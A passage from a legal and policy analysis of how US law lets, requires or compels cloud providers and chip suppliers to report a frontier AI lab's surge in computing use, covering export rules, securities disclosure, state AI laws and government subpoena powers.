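The Act therefore leaves landlords and chip makers freest to report, but they know least about a lab. Cloud providers are best placed to notice a change, but they are also the suppliers most likely to break the law by reporting it.

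### Trade secrets and individual employees

A lab's plans for computing power can also be a trade secret. Federal law protects business information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the information is valuable because others don't know it. An order for thousands of chips for internal research could qualify, since knowing about it could help a rival plan. A supplier that promised secrecy and then reported the order to an official could face a claim, even though the official is not a competitor.

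The lab would struggle to show that a confidential report had done it much harm. A separate criminal law generally forbids federal officials from disclosing trade secrets they learn in their work, so the information would keep most of its commercial value unless somebody leaked the report.

Section 1833(b) of title 18 protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An "individual" normally means a human being, so a supplier probably couldn't claim this protection for a report made in the company's name.

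This immunity is of little use to a cloud provider's employee if the lab is breaking no law. She can't reasonably suspect a crime just because a client wants more chips. She might qualify if she suspected that the lab had lied to a regulator about how much computing power it had, even if she turned out to be wrong. She would still be at some risk, because the section doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court refused to dismiss an insurer's trade-secret claim against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because it didn't yet have enough facts to decide whether he was immune. An employee could therefore spend months in court before the immunity helped her.

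The Stored Communications Act binds providers, so it is unclear whether it would apply to an account manager who called an official against her employer's instructions. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees who report a serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers people who handle safety risks for an AI developer, so it would not protect an account manager at a company that only supplies computing power.

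European law is slightly more permissive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, so it protects the names of lab staff on an order but generally not the number of chips. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects those who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. This is broader than the US immunity, because a company can rely on it and the wrongdoing doesn't have to be illegal. But a supplier would still need evidence of wrongdoing by the lab, and an unexplained order for chips isn't enough.

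## Laws and proposals that make suppliers report without being asked

A standing duty is a legal duty to report certain facts without being asked. If suppliers had a standing duty to report large orders, they would no longer have to weigh a client's anger against a vague worry about AI. Their contracts would rarely prevent them from reporting, since most allow disclosures that the law requires. But none of the US rules in the table would require the provider in the opening example to report its client. Officials and lawmakers wrote them to keep chips from foreign adversaries, to inform investors or to oversee the labs themselves.

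| Rule or proposal | Who reports | About whom | What triggers it | Would it catch a US lab's surge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule of November 2026, data-centre control | Chip exporters and foreign data centres, when they apply for a licence | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries, or with a parent there | Access to computing power equal to about 760 H100 chips | No |
| Export rule of November 2026, monthly reports | Exporters | Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent | Any covered shipment to one of five countries | Only if the chips go to one of those countries |
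| Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 | Cloud providers | Foreign customers | A large training run that could aid cyberattacks | No |
| Securities law | Suppliers listed on a stock market | Large clients, often unnamed | A client's share of revenue, among other things | Late, and usually inside a total |
| State laws on frontier AI | AI developers | Themselves | Safety incidents and risk assessments | Perhaps, but through the lab |

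### The data-centre control of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. Companies based in China could not legally buy the best ones, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand moved there from China.

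In November 2026 BIS responded with an interim final rule, which is a rule that takes effect before public comment ends. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from getting around export limits "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers that concerned BIS: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance. An out-of-control research project at a US lab could contribute to some of the same dangers, but the rule sorts users by nationality.

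Under the data-centre control, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

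BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of how powerful a chip is. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review also puts the limit at 758 H100s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. With newer hardware, five racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems would reach it. The limit counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a data centre with 100,000 H100s would stay below it if its Chinese customers had access to only 700.

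A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab. At the 34 percent utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, it would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that US developers once had to report. If Congress applied the same 758-H100 limit to US clients, every frontier lab would always be far above it, as would many companies far from the frontier, so an official would learn nothing from a lab having crossed it.

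### Why a supplier can't simply avoid asking

The provider in the opening example may prefer not to know why its client wants more chips, because knowing could create a duty or force an awkward decision. The November rule makes it harder for exporters to rely on not knowing. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks knowledge, an exporter has to collect information about how the foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anybody in a restricted country owns or controls them.

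If the data centre refuses to provide enough information or cannot do so, BIS treats this as a warning sign. The exporter must resolve it before the sale, or BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use. Congress could create a similar rule for domestic sales, for example by requiring suppliers to report any very large order that the client declined to explain.

The checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the control also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country uses the computing power to train AI models for a restricted company, or merely provides models to one. A US lab that rents chips in Norway and sells model access to a Chinese-owned company could face questions from its Norwegian supplier. The supplier would learn something about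 who uses the lab's models, but not why the lab wanted more chips for internal research.

BIS also applied the control to changes after delivery, which rules covering only sales would miss. If a foreign data centre later gives restricted companies more than the permitted computing power, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get one. But the rule is concerned with new foreign users, so a US lab could switch every chip it rents abroad from serving customers to running research agents without needing a licence.

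The data-centre control is mainly a licensing rule, so BIS learns about a customer when somebody applies for a licence. An exporter that has suspicions about a sale can drop it without telling BIS. The clearest reporting duty in this part of the rule covers data centres that serve restricted companies only with recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. These data centres need no licence, but the exporter must report the arrangement. BIS has also told companies that broke an older version of the restriction that they "should" voluntarily disclose the breach, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

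### Monthly reports on US companies

Another part of the November rule does make suppliers report on US companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. If the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, they don't need a licence but must report the shipment to BIS.

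National Law Review (2026) lists what these reports must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. Exporters must report every covered shipment, so they don't have to decide whether an order is suspicious.

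Suppose the provider in the opening example meets part of its client's request by putting 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Malaysian data centre. National Law Review puts a B200 at 36,000 TPP, so the shipment would total 1.8 billion TPP, or 150 times the limit in the data-centre control. BIS would receive a report of the shipment within about a month. If it compared that report with earlier ones, it could see that the US company was suddenly sending far more computing power to Malaysia.

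BIS might still not learn that the shipment was for the lab. The cloud company would be the recipient, and it isn't clear that a lab renting the chips counts as an end user. BIS had long advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. The report also has no field for the order's purpose, and it comes only after the chips have shipped, possibly many months after the lab first asked for them.

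A larger gap is that the rule does not cover chips installed in US data centres. National Law Review points out that these chips have not been exported, and that the rule covers transfers only within foreign countries. So Nvidia has nothing to report under this rule when it supplies Oracle's site in Texas or SpaceX's in Memphis. The rule does cover US companies' data centres abroad, since WilmerHale found no exception for them. But a lab that wanted to avoid attention could run its research in the United States and serve foreign customers from Malaysia.

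The share of demand that BIS can see this way may also shrink. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the president has talked about restricting US companies' data centres abroad, although it is unclear whether he will. If he did, labs would put more of their chips in the US.

Even so, the monthly reports are a useful precedent because they show that the government can require a supplier to report its sales to US companies that have done nothing wrong. They also largely avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because the duty falls on the company that ships the hardware rather than the one that rents it out.

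BIS has imposed customer checks elsewhere in the supply chain too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries, which make chips for other companies, to vet and report on some newer chip designers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made checks on remote users a condition for certain chip exports to China. Both rules are meant to expose hidden Chinese buyers, so neither is likely to reveal how a US lab uses its computing power, even if the lab designs its own chip and becomes a foundry's customer.

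### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS may lack the power to enforce all of the November rule. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate chip rentals. The bill would extend BIS's controls beyond physical exports to foreign adversaries' remote access to technology. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law as of 18 November.

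The bill would help little with a US lab even if it passed, because it concerns foreign users. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, has a similar limit because it concerns exported chips. It would require those chips to have a way to verify their location. A company with an export licence would have to tell BIS promptly if it received credible information that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be, had been diverted to another user, or had been tampered with. This would be a standing duty to report what the supplier happens to learn, but it would not apply to 100,000 chips working as expected in Texas.

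Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department came closer to a reporting duty for cloud companies in January 2024, when it proposed a rule based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers under false names. It called for a know-your-customer rule, a duty to verify who a client is and sometimes what the client does. The second, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, called for reports about foreign customers who trained large models.

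Under the proposal, a US cloud provider would have had to identify its foreign customers and their owners, make sure its foreign resellers did the same, and certify its procedures to the Commerce Department every year. If a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large AI model that might be used in cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated amount of computing and the expected dates of the training run, so an official could have heard about a run before it finished.

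The department put off setting the exact technical threshold. A fixed number in the rule would have been hard to update, but without one, providers couldn't tell how many customers they would have to report.

The proposal would have missed the lab in the opening example. The lab is American, and the provider would have had to report only deals made by or for foreign customers. The lab also wants the chips for internal research, which may mean running agents rather than training a model. If Congress changed the proposal only to include US customers, a provider would still not have to report a lab that used 100,000 more chips for inference.

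The Commerce Department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had issued no final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the instruction to collect reports on training. The November 2026 rule addresses a similar concern about foreign users but puts the main burden on exporters and foreign data centres rather than the US cloud companies that rent out chips at home.

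### What suppliers have to tell investors

Securities law requires a supplier listed on a US stock market to publish accounts every quarter, whether its clients are American or foreign. Some of what it publishes can reveal a surge in demand.

Accounting standards require a company to disclose how much of its revenue comes from any customer that provides 10 percent or more, but not the customer's name, so Nvidia could report two very large customers without identifying them. The 10 percent threshold is also very high for a hyperscaler. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so a client would have had to spend over $28 billion to reach it. The $24.1 billion that Microsoft booked from OpenAI a year later would have fallen short of even that. Microsoft probably published the OpenAI figure because accounting rules require a company to disclose significant dealings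 with a business in which it holds an influential stake. A supplier with no such stake could leave a similar client unmentioned in its accounts.

The remaining performance obligation, which is revenue a company has contracted but not yet earned, gives an earlier signal because it rises when a client signs a contract rather than when the chips arrive. For example, Oracle disclosed at the end of June 2025 that it had signed a cloud contract, with a client it did not name, that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. In September it reported that its remaining performance obligation had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in three months. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next day that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle.

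Anyone who read Oracle's accounts could see an extraordinary jump in demand, so a supplier can hardly keep such a large order secret for long. But the accounts didn't explain what the chips were for, and it took journalists to connect the jump to OpenAI. The jump stood out because Oracle was small compared with the contract. A lab's order for another $20 billion of capacity would be much harder to notice in the $677 billion that Microsoft reports.

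A supplier sometimes has to publish the contract itself. A company must normally announce a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business within four business days. Selling capacity is ordinary business for a cloud company, so most orders don't require this announcement. The company must still file an ordinary contract if its business substantially depends on it, but it may remove terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. CoreWeave's published contract with OpenAI, for instance, has such terms removed.

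These reports would give a late warning. Suppose that on 1 July a lab asks for twice as many chips, and it signs a contract by the end of the month. A large listed supplier has 40 days after the end of September to file its quarterly report, so the order might first appear on 9 November, more than four months after the request. A supplier whose financial year ended in September would have 60 days, and a privately held supplier might publish nothing.

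If a lab moved reserved chips to different work, the change would never appear in the accounts. A request that the supplier refused would not appear either, even though it might show an official that the lab was in a hurry.

### State laws and the White House accord

New state laws on frontier AI address internal use more directly, but they apply to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers.

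Google, Amazon and Microsoft may have duties under these laws for models they develop themselves, but renting chips to a lab doesn't oblige them to report on it. A lab that told California its internal use was modest might therefore be the only company reporting on that use, while its cloud provider held records that could contradict the lab.

California came close to making cloud companies responsible for checking clients. Its legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have covered anyone who operated a computing cluster with a maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Using the 16-bit speed of an H100, that is about 101,000 chips:

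10^20 ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 101,000

When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was, its business purpose and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. The bill made no exception for US customers, so it would have covered OpenAI as well as a Chinese company.

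Even SB 1047 wouldn't have required these operators to report customers without being asked. They would have given their records to the state's attorney general on request. In the opening example, the provider would have had to ask about the lab's purpose and record the answer, but it wouldn't have had to tell anyone until an official asked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's later law kept duties for developers but left out the checks on customers.

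The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies signed it, including Nvidia and Google, which both supply other labs. The companies are supposed to police themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The main commitments concern internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help a company notice a problem with its own AI, but they don't cover its clients' conduct. An auditor at Google might examine how Google DeepMind uses chips, but would have no obvious reason to ask what Anthropic had ordered from Google's cloud business.

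### Proposals that would include US labs

Researchers have proposed schemes that would cover domestic labs. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed rules for cloud companies similar to those that make banks verify their customers and report suspicious activity. The rules would apply to customers who use enough computing power to develop a frontier model. Egan and Heim hoped the scheme would, among other things, give warning of sudden advances in AI capabilities.

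Under their scheme, the government would work with industry to set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and update it as frontier models grew. Cloud companies would verify the customers above it, keep records and report those that posed a high risk. The government would need staff who could interpret the reports and enforce the rules. It would also try to persuade other countries to adopt similar schemes, so that customers couldn't avoid the rules by moving abroad. Egan and Heim pointed out that computing power is easier to control when a customer rents it, because a cloud company can cut off access at any time, whereas a chip maker can't easily take back a chip.

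In 2024, Heim and colleagues extended the idea by proposing that cloud companies secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers were doing and help enforce the rules. The last two roles would go much further than reporting. A provider would check a lab's declared use against telemetry, and might have to suspend a customer that broke the law if a regulator ordered it to.

The proposals would cover US customers and call for extra scrutiny where a provider and a lab are closely linked. An outside auditor could compare such a provider's reports with its billing records and electricity use. The extra scrutiny would also let a regulator check whether a provider with its own lab was reporting a competitor's orders more readily than its own lab's.

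The proposals don't define a reportable surge. If a supplier had to report only "unusual" demand, it would have to decide how much demand it expected from the client and whether the difference mattered. Two suppliers could reach opposite conclusions about the same order. A report would also look like an accusation, and a supplier that wanted to protect its client could usually find an innocent explanation for the order.

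A simpler rule would require each supplier to report every month the total computing power it provides to each client above a high threshold. The regulator could then work out for itself which labs had grown faster than expected, even if a lab had split its order among several suppliers. The reports could also include capacity that a client had requested but not yet received, which would warn the regulator several months earlier. A lab would have less reason to blame its supplier for reporting, because every supplier would have to do so.

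Neither such totals nor a breakdown between training and inference would show whether a lab had moved its existing chips from serving customers to running research agents. The regulator would still have to ask the lab about its internal use, but could compare the answer with the suppliers' figures.

### The objections

Privacy is a serious objection to checks on every cloud customer, because providers would have to collect identity documents from millions of people and small companies. The objection is weaker against a rule for clients with tens of thousands of chips, because it would cover very few companies and the reports could leave out the contents of their work. But those companies would still have to trust the government with valuable business secrets. If officials collected every lab's orders in one place, foreign spies would have a strong reason to break in, and a leak could start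 the race between labs that confidential reporting is supposed to prevent.

It is also hard to set a threshold that stays useful. One based on training runs would miss the computing power used to run AI agents. One based on total processing performance (TPP) would account for faster chips but not for better software. The regulator would therefore have to revise the threshold often, and a lab that expected to fall just below it might arrange its contracts to stay under it.

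The cost to suppliers depends on what they have to report. Their billing already requires them to count the chips they rent out, so reporting a monthly total would cost little. Classifying workloads would cost more and produce false alarms. Identity checks can burden small providers more than hyperscalers, which already have lawyers and compliance staff. A high threshold would exempt most small providers, but not neoclouds that serve a frontier lab.

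The chip industry worries most about losing foreign customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme BIS has since rescinded, controlled a vast range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". It argued that the rule was poorly calibrated and risked undermining US leadership (SIA, 2025). The concern is reasonable for a rule that could delay or block a sale. A foreign company might also avoid US clouds if it expected them to report its work to the US government.

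This objection is much weaker against a reporting duty limited to US labs. SIA was criticising licences and national quotas, and a monthly report would not stop any sale. A US lab also couldn't easily avoid the duty by going abroad, because it needs enormous data centres and mostly relies on US suppliers. It might build more of its own capacity instead, so the duty would have to cover chip makers and the labs' own data centres as well as cloud companies.

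The Stored Communications Act has no general exception for reports that an agency decides to require, so a client could still sue its cloud provider for obeying a rule that Congress had not clearly authorized. A new law could settle the conflict by explicitly requiring the reports and adding a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability when they report in good faith. Congress has done this for child sexual abuse material, which cloud companies must report when they learn of it, and the Act expressly permits those reports.

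## What authorities can demand from a supplier

The standing duties now in force would not reveal to an official that a US lab had sharply increased its internal research. An official who learns of it another way can try compelled production, which means issuing a binding demand for a supplier's records.

Suppose a lab rents 300,000 chips from one cloud provider. A Commerce Department official hears that the lab now uses 180,000 of them for its own research, up from 60,000, and wants the provider's records to check. Nobody alleges a crime. The lab has ordered no extra chips, so its bill hasn't changed, and the provider could see a change only in its telemetry.

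The official usually can't get customer records just by asking the provider, because the Stored Communications Act bans most voluntary disclosures of such records to a government agency. The table lists the main US powers that could force the provider to answer.

| Power | What the authority needs | Can it stop the provider from telling the lab? | Penalty for refusing | Would it work here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
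| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | A purpose linked to national defence | No | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Perhaps, but privacy law may limit it |
| Grand jury subpoena | A criminal investigation | Yes, if a judge agrees | Contempt of court | No |
| Court order under 18 U.S.C. 2703(d) | Facts linking the records to a criminal investigation | Yes, if a judge agrees | Contempt of court | No |
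| FTC order under section 6(b) | The FTC's approval, but no suspected offence | No | About $700 a day | Perhaps, but slowly |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee with a legislative purpose | No | A fine and up to a year in jail | Yes, if a committee is willing |
| National security letter | A terrorism or counter-intelligence investigation | Yes | Contempt of court | No |
| Foreign-intelligence court order | Usually a link to a foreign power | Yes | Contempt of court | No |

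### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to make sure that industry could supply the military. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can also require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Presidents have delegated this power to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries.

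An official using Section 705 doesn't have to suspect the lab or the provider of an offence, and can require a company to keep new records and write new reports. An ordinary subpoena for documents covers only those the provider already has, and the provider may never have worked out which chips the lab used for internal research.

Before the official can send the demand, a competent authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition should be easy to meet. California receives summaries of labs' assessments of the risks from internal use, but these don't have to include the number of chips a lab uses.

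Linking the demand to national defence is harder. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of national defence, which includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 expressly allows studies of whether US industry can support national defence. A survey of how much AI computing the country has, and what it is used for, would fit that purpose fairly well. A demand about one lab's research agents would look more like an investigation of the lab, and the provider's lawyers could object that it had little to do with defence production.

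If the provider defied a subpoena, the government could ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal can also bring a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a hyperscaler, and a year in prison, which an executive would take more seriously. Lying is far riskier, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something that matters to its work can bring up to five years in prison.

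### The cluster reports under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act to require the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers of the most powerful models had to describe their training, security and safety tests. Companies that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order initially set the threshold for a cluster at about 101,000 H100 chips, the same level that California's SB 1047 later used.

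The second kind of report came close to a standing duty on cloud providers, since they own many of the largest clusters. It applied even if every client was American. But the order covered how much computing power a cluster had, not which clients used it or for what. The provider in the example would have reported its 300,000 chips if they were all in one cluster, but the report would not have changed when the lab moved 120,000 of them to research.

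In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to report large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Revoking the 2023 order did not change section 705, so a president could start a similar programme without asking Congress. Critics of the order argued that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, and that it gave the president no general power to oversee AI. The government revoked the order before any court settled that argument.

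### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately done so for only a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The latest extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (*Congressional Record*, 2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September as part of a law that also funds the government (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

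The next extension may depend on another funding law. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes several possible outcomes, including a funding law that would last only until January or March 2027. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would instead renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031 and raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

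It is unclear whether section 705 would survive another lapse of the Defense Production Act. Under its own text, the power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) omits section 705 from its list of provisions that don't expire. A provider that received a demand during a lapse would therefore have grounds to challenge it. A lapse wouldn't protect a provider from punishment for an earlier refusal, because the Act allows prosecutions for offences committed before it expired.

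Title 10, §4818 of the U.S. Code is a possible substitute. It gives the president almost the same power in almost the same words, but only for the purposes of a few chapters of military law on the defence industrial base. To use it, the official would have to connect a commercial lab's research to one of those chapters.

### What the privacy law lets an agency demand

The Stored Communications Act limits government demands for customer records as well as voluntary disclosures. Under section 2703 of title 18, an agency can use a grand jury subpoena, or an administrative subpoena that another statute authorises, to make a cloud provider disclose basic facts such as the customer's name, the length and types of service, session times and the source of payment. To get other records, such as telemetry, the agency normally needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order.

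A judge can issue an order under section 2703(d) only if the agency offers "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant requires stronger evidence. Tripling internal research isn't a crime, so the agency would have no evidence to support either application.

If there were signs that the lab had lied to a federal agency or defrauded investors about its use of computing power, a grand jury could investigate. A grand jury hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges, and it needs little more than a suspicion of a crime to investigate. Prosecutors could also seek an order for the telemetry. But secrecy rules would generally stop them from giving grand jury material to a Commerce Department office that wanted it for AI policy.

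Section 705 of the Defense Production Act seems to let the president demand information from anyone, while section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act lets the government demand customer records "only" in the ways it lists. A provider could argue that the Stored Communications Act takes priority because Congress passed it later and it deals specifically with such records. No court has resolved this conflict for records of computing power. The provider might still obey a section 705 subpoena, because it could claim the good-faith defence if the lab sued.

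The official could avoid the conflict by asking a company that the privacy law doesn't cover. The electricity company and the chip designer are free to answer, but neither can see how the lab divides its chips. The official could also send the demand to the lab itself, but the official wanted the provider's records to check what the lab says. Section 705 allows sworn testimony, so the lab's staff would at least face a penalty for lying.

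Under section 2703(f), an agency can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal demand. The agency can extend this by another 90 days by asking again, and no judge has to approve either request. This could save telemetry that the provider would otherwise delete, but it doesn't let the agency read the data.

### The FTC and Congress

The FTC still uses section 6(b), under which it studied cloud companies' partnerships with labs. In September 2025, for example, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions.

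An order about internal computing would have to serve the FTC's own work on competition and consumer protection. The agency could reasonably ask whether cloud companies give their own labs more chips than they give competitors. A study of whether a lab's agents were speeding up AI research would be harder to justify, unless the FTC could connect it to competition.

The FTC is also a federal agency, so the Stored Communications Act limits what it can demand from a cloud provider about a particular customer. It could question the lab directly, as it did in the partnership study, but that study took a year. In that time, the lab could have finished the project that worried the official.

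A company that ignores a 6(b) order pays about $700 a day, starting 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default. The FTC can also ask a court to enforce the order. Anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in a required report can face up to three years in prison.

Congress has a stronger claim than the Commerce Department to a supplier's detailed records. A committee can issue a subpoena if the subject is within its remit and the information could help Congress legislate. An inquiry into whether the country needs a law on internal AI research would easily qualify. The Stored Communications Act limits what providers can disclose to a "department or agency" of the United States, and Congress is probably neither. A committee might therefore be able to demand billing records and telemetry that the Commerce Department could not, though not the contents of the lab's work.

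The official can't issue such a subpoena and would have to persuade a committee to issue one. If the provider refused to comply, the full House or Senate would normally have to vote to hold it in contempt, and the Justice Department would then decide whether to prosecute. The Constitution also protects what members of Congress say in official proceedings, so the provider couldn't rely on them to keep a lab's plans secret.

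The lab could go to court to delay a supplier's handover of information. In 2022 the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Salesforce, a software company that handled emails for the Republican National Committee (RNC). The RNC sued. A federal judge ruled for the House committee, but an appeals court blocked the handover while it considered the case, and the House committee eventually withdrew the subpoena.

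### Intelligence powers

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. Under section 2709 of title 18, it must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities (broadly, spying). The FBI can use the letter to get only a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone-style billing records. The law covers companies that carry communications, and a cloud provider could argue that renting out chips doesn't count.

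The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also fits the example poorly. A court order to monitor a company inside the United States normally requires probable cause that the company is a foreign power or working for one. Section 702 of the Act, which allows surveillance without individual court orders, covers only foreigners outside the country. A broader power to demand business records lapsed in 2020, and the remaining version covers businesses such as car-rental and storage companies.

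These powers could matter if the FBI suspected that foreign spies had broken into the lab's systems and were running a stolen model on the lab's cloud account. A rise in computing use might then be evidence of spying. But agents could probably learn more from the lab itself, which, as the victim, would have good reason to cooperate. An official worried only about the lab's own research has no foreign target to name, even if the research has large consequences for national security.

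### When a supplier may warn the lab

A provider that receives a demand will usually want to tell its client, and its contract may require it to try. Section 705 doesn't forbid this. It requires the government to keep the information confidential if the provider asks, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison. FTC orders and congressional subpoenas don't stop the recipient from telling its client either, though the agency or committee may ask it to keep the demand quiet.

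In a criminal case, a judge can forbid the provider from telling anyone about the demand. The government must show reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, help a suspect flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, saying it had received nearly 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months and that most had no end date. It dropped the case the next year, after the department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year or less.

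The Justice Department also advised prosecutors in 2017 to seek a company's data from the company itself before going to its cloud provider, unless that would compromise the investigation. So even in a criminal case, a frontier lab would often learn of the request before its cloud provider did.

A national security letter can bar the provider from disclosing it if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as danger to national security. The provider can challenge the ban in court. Orders from the foreign-intelligence court normally require secrecy too.

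The powers most likely to work in the example are thus the ones that leave the provider free to warn the lab. If the official asked for current figures, a lab that knew about the demand could move its research agents to its own data centre before the provider answered. The lab couldn't change the provider's old measurements, so the official would do better to ask for those from several past months. The provider must also be careful what it tells the lab, because its staff could face serious criminal charges if it helped the lab destroy records to obstruct the inquiry.

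### Officials have to know what to ask

Government officials need a reason to use any of these powers. The law requires one for criminal and intelligence demands. Section 705 and section 6(b) don't require suspicion of a particular company, but the agency still has to define a purpose, choose the recipients and write the questions. If the official in the example hadn't heard that the lab's internal computing had tripled, the provider probably wouldn't have received a demand.

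The official's tip could come from an employee of the lab, a journalist or the lab's own figures on how much of its research AI does. A lab that wanted to avoid questions could stop publishing those figures, and the official might then hear nothing until the lab released its next product.

The wording of a demand matters as much as its timing. If the official asks how many chips the lab rents, the provider can truthfully answer 300,000, the same number as before the change. Asking how many chips are training models won't help either if the new work is done by agents running on inference. It would be most useful to request monthly measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity, though even these would leave some doubt about what the agents were doing.

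Commerce could rely less on tips by using section 705 to ask every large cloud provider the same questions each quarter, whether or not it suspected any of their clients. Providers would then have a standing duty to report, and the unresolved conflict with the privacy law would come up every quarter.

### What the European Commission can demand

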